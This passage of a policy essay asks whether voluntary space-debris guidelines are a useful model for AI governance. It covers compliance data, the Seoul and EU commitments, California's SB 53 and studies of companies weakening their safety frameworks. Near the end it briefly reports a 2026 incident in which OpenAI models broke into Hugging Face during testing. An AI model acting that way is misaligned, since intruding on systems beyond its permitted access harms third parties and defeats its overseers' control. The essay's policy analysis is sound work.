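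Voting explains some of the speed. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In COPUOS, that objection would have blocked the appointments. Majority voting removes the veto, but it also gives up the consent of every major power, which made the space guidelines attractive as a model. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, and a panel that the US government voted against may influence them less than the slowly negotiated space guidelines influence satellite operators.

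### Legitimacy, geopolitics and money

Defenders of COPUOS reply that its size is worth the delay. It had 110 members in 2026, and four more countries (the Bahamas, Kyrgyzstan, Serbia and Uganda) applied to join that June. Few of the newcomers are major space powers. Malta, admitted that year, told the committee that every state should have a voice on outer space "regardless of its size", according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*. Jenet and colleagues also stressed that COPUOS is the only global forum where established and emerging space nations all sit together. States that helped to write a rule have less reason to dismiss it as someone else's. This matters for AI too, because most countries will use systems built elsewhere.

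Martinez, a supporter of COPUOS, accepts that its growing membership strengthens its legitimacy but makes consensus harder, so that decisions come more slowly and their substance has to be "watered down". Members nonetheless remain firmly attached to the consensus rule. The reforms they are considering, such as shorter reports, fewer agenda items and more work between sessions, would save time but leave the veto in place.

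The defenders also blame outside events for the recent delays. Tension among the major space powers affects whatever they discuss, and the UN is short of cash because members pay late or not at all. The UN cut the June 2026 session from eight days to seven, and some documents reached delegations only on the final afternoon. A year earlier, the United Nations (2025) had recorded concern about sharp cuts to the working groups' meetings between sessions. Lack of money made a difficult session worse, and it has nothing to do with whether guidelines are binding.

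Geopolitics explains less than the defenders suggest. Relations among the major powers were already poor in the summer of 2025, but the working group still agreed on its report and the committee adopted its own. The dispute over "developing countries" was new in 2026, and the consensus rule let it hold up unrelated business. An AI forum would also include the United States, China and Russia, so it could not count on better relations among its members.

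The defenders are more convincing when they say that soft law is not to blame. A treaty would have needed the same governments to agree, and then to ratify it. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, describes space treaty-making as stalled because any new treaty or amendment would need a grand bargain among more than 110 parties with different priorities. He proposes a regular conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty, like those common in environmental agreements, which could define the treaty's vague terms without amending it. That would give diplomats a new place to negotiate, but they would still have to agree. It would also be of little immediate use for AI, which has no worldwide treaty for such a conference to interpret.

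## Where the two readings part, and what the evidence shows

Those who see the guidelines as a model assume that voluntary norms change what operators do and that states turn the useful ones into law, while those who see them as a warning doubt both assumptions. Either reading applies to AI only if AI resembles spaceflight in the ways that matter.

### Debris disposal

The effect of a voluntary norm should be easiest to see in debris disposal, because analysts can measure it from the ground. The European Space Agency publishes yearly estimates of how many satellites and rocket stages clear the busiest orbits after their missions. The following figures, from the May 2026 edition (ESA 2026), exclude objects that would fall back within the time limit anyway. Over the last decade, the share of satellites in low Earth orbit that met the 25-year limit ranged from 5 to 85 per cent, with a rising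 trend. Against the newer five-year limit, the range was 5 to 65 per cent. Rocket stages did better, at 45 to 90 per cent for the 25-year limit and 30 to 80 per cent for the five-year limit. ESA still considers these levels too low and wants close to 100 per cent.

These figures cannot show what the LTS Guidelines achieved. Neither time limit comes from the Guidelines, and an operator may be complying because its national licence requires it. ESA also adopted the five-year limit for its own missions in 2023.

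The satellites themselves also changed. Constellation operators tend to fly low, where the thin upper atmosphere drags dead satellites down, so almost 90 per cent of their satellites meet the 25-year limit without manoeuvring. *Zero Debris Introduction* (Lemmens, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most popular orbits now meet the limit "by selection". Operators may have chosen these orbits for commercial reasons, since lower orbits also shorten signal delays. ESA also links part of the rise in active disposal to constellations. Only 57 per cent of satellites heavier than a tonne that ended their missions since 2020 will come down within 25 years.

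It would help to compare operators in similar orbits whose regulators had adopted the guidelines with those whose regulators had not. ESA's report does not allow this comparison because the agency deliberately leaves out who owns each object. ESA describes the report as a response to the guidelines' call to raise awareness, but it began publishing the report in 2017, two years before COPUOS adopted the guidelines.

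Binding rules have a mixed record as well. *Legal regime sustainability in outer space* cites an estimate that by 2005 only 30 per cent of operators in geostationary orbit, far above the constellations, were moving their dying satellites out of the way. The article treats the international radio rules that covered this as binding. ESA puts the rate of successful clearance there at 70 to 90 per cent over the last decade. The article credits the improvement to closer scrutiny after a working American satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009. If that is right, fear of collisions improved compliance more than the rules' legal status did.

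### What AI companies promised

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework should set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company will keep risks below them. If the company cannot do so, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. Companies may revise their approach but must explain the changes publicly.

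No outside body checks whether companies keep the promises they made in Seoul. Each company reports on itself and describes what part outsiders play, "if any". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published only narrower documents. The other 12 had frameworks. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had only three to compare. That increase, under a deadline, is the best evidence that the Seoul promises changed anything, though the change was in what companies published.

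The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is backed by a regulator, the European Commission. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Chinese companies had not signed either, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) noted in January. Signatories with the most capable models must give their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and arrange independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

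### How the companies score

The broadest test of companies' promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13. On protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

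A zero here means the researchers found no public proof. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. A high score is also ambiguous, because a company might have done the same things without promising to.

The Seoul frameworks fare worse on paper. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. The standard is demanding, because those industries have had decades to develop their practice. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often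 because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The Seoul text had called for thresholds whose breach could be assessed.

These scores describe documents that companies keep rewriting. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, although the companies also added 173 new commitments. For eight of the pairs, the company had published some account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. These accounts omitted 64 per cent of the significant changes or mentioned them only in general terms. For instance, an earlier version of Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version referred only to "historical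 rates", but DeepMind described the thresholds as sharper in its announcement.

Language models did much of the coding for the study, and no human checked it independently of Zhu, so the percentages are approximate. When other models repeated part of the work, the changes went in the same direction. The finding is awkward for the companies, which had promised in Seoul to be open about changes and the reasons for them.

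It is hard to judge the EU code's effect by comparing signatories with non-signatories because, as with satellites, the groups differ in too many other ways. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose, found signatories 11.2 points ahead but attributed little of this to policy, since the code had appeared partway through the scoring. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found almost no gap across 39 models (27.6 against 26.3). Signatories disclosed more about how to use their models and less about training data and computing power. Companies that release their models openly have to disclose more, and they were more common among the non-signatories.

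### From promise to duty

*Legal regime sustainability in outer space* argues that soft law can weaken binding law, because when someone ignores a non-binding text without penalty, the treaties behind it also lose authority. Its example is India, which destroyed one of its own satellites in a March 2019 weapons test while taking part in the LTS negotiations. NASA's administrator complained to Congress that nobody was facing consequences.

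The test shows that a state could ignore an emerging norm with few consequences, but not that the treaties would have been stronger without the guidelines, because no binding ban on such tests was close to agreement. The article also proposes making the guidelines binding through national legislation and, in time, customary law, a remedy that defenders of soft law would welcome. So far, debris rules have become binding only through national legislation.

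AI safety frameworks became a legal duty much faster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two years after the Seoul summit. The law took its content from developers' voluntary practice and was a response to how uneven that practice was. The legislature, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), reasoned that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but did not all report consistently or sufficiently.

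Under SB 53, large developers must now publish a framework, report critical safety incidents, and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break their own framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. Enforceable promises could give companies a reason to promise less. Zhu found no sign of this so far, as the share of changes that weakened commitments fell slightly, from 78 per cent before SB 53 took effect to 72 per cent after. But companies' accounts did not become more complete.

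In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act came before the code. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*), but the powers over general-purpose models started on time.

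The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". The voluntary code has therefore become a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details of recent safety incidents. It also carried an open letter urging EU leaders to follow such questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

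These cases count against the claim that soft law displaces binding law, but they are consistent with a weaker version of it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53, the law that passed, required less, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying weakened it further. It mostly made compulsory what leading companies already did. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, called the narrower scope a mistake.

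California has since moved towards stricter rules. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent verification and emergency shutdown (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), though no Californian law yet requires an audit. A bill from the attorney general and a state senator would go further and set "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). The main threat to these efforts is a US Justice Department task force that is targeting state AI laws, including California's. SB 53 will look like a first step if verification becomes compulsory, but if the law stays as it is, the sceptics can fairly say that it went no further than voluntary practice.

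### How far AI resembles spaceflight

States agreed on the LTS Guidelines, whereas companies made the AI commitments. A company can act on its own promise without waiting for a regulator, but it can also rewrite the promise alone, and by Zhu's counts such changes usually loosen it. In COPUOS, any member can veto a change, which makes the guidelines hard to update but also hard to weaken. On this point the space precedent looks better than current AI practice, at least for governments that want a stable minimum. The EU code offers a way to test whether outside control of the text matters, because companies sign it but cannot edit it. If signatories' frameworks hold steady on matters in the code and loosen elsewhere, that is probably because the companies cannot loosen the code itself.

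The Outer Space Treaty matters more for the reading of the guidelines as a warning. Frontier AI has no global equivalent of the treaty's Article VI, which led regulators to issue licences, so a voluntary AI text gains force only where a government chooses to legislate. Some governments have done so without a treaty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe, but not to models that a company develops and uses elsewhere. Uuk reports that EU officials are again seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Two outcomes would show whether domestic law can substitute for a treaty: whether Chinese developers that did not sign the code still meet the AI Act's duties, and whether the state laws survive federal challenge.

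Outsiders can also see far more of what happens in orbit than in AI development. ESA calculates compliance from American military tracking data and a Russian catalogue, so it does not have to rely on operators' own reports. But a manoeuvre to avoid a collision can look like routine steering, which makes guideline B.4 harder to check than disposal. For AI, outsiders can test released models and compare published documents, but training and internal use happen on the companies' own computers. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this puts pressure on evaluators to soften their findings.

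This difference is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the guidelines, because voluntary reporting matters more when others can't observe the activity themselves. The AI Office's new power to demand access to models could narrow the difference. Its evaluations will be most informative where they test something a company has already declared. If the declarations prove accurate, self-reporting may be good enough for a voluntary AI agreement. Otherwise, the agreement would need inspections from the start.

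The last difference is who gets hurt. Debris threatens the operators who create it, while a misused or uncontrolled AI system may mainly harm people with no connection to its developer. That favours the warning, though less than it first appears. *Space Sustainability* (2026), a chapter from the Swiss university EPFL, points out that an operator pays the full cost of limiting its debris but shares the benefit with everyone, even competitors that do nothing. Ignoring the problem was therefore rational for decades. Operators do have a self-interest in limiting debris, but sharing the benefit weakens it, and much of the recent improvement came in low orbits, where compliance costs little.

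A direct stake does not guarantee visible compliance in AI either. Theft of model weights would hurt the company that trained the model, yet weight security scored conspicuously low in the study by Wang and colleagues. The companies may have neglected it, or they may have protected their weights well without disclosing how. Auditors with inside access could find out which, then compare how much companies spend guarding against dangers to themselves with how much they spend guarding against dangers to others. A large gap would mean that voluntary rules can do less for AI than the space precedent suggests.
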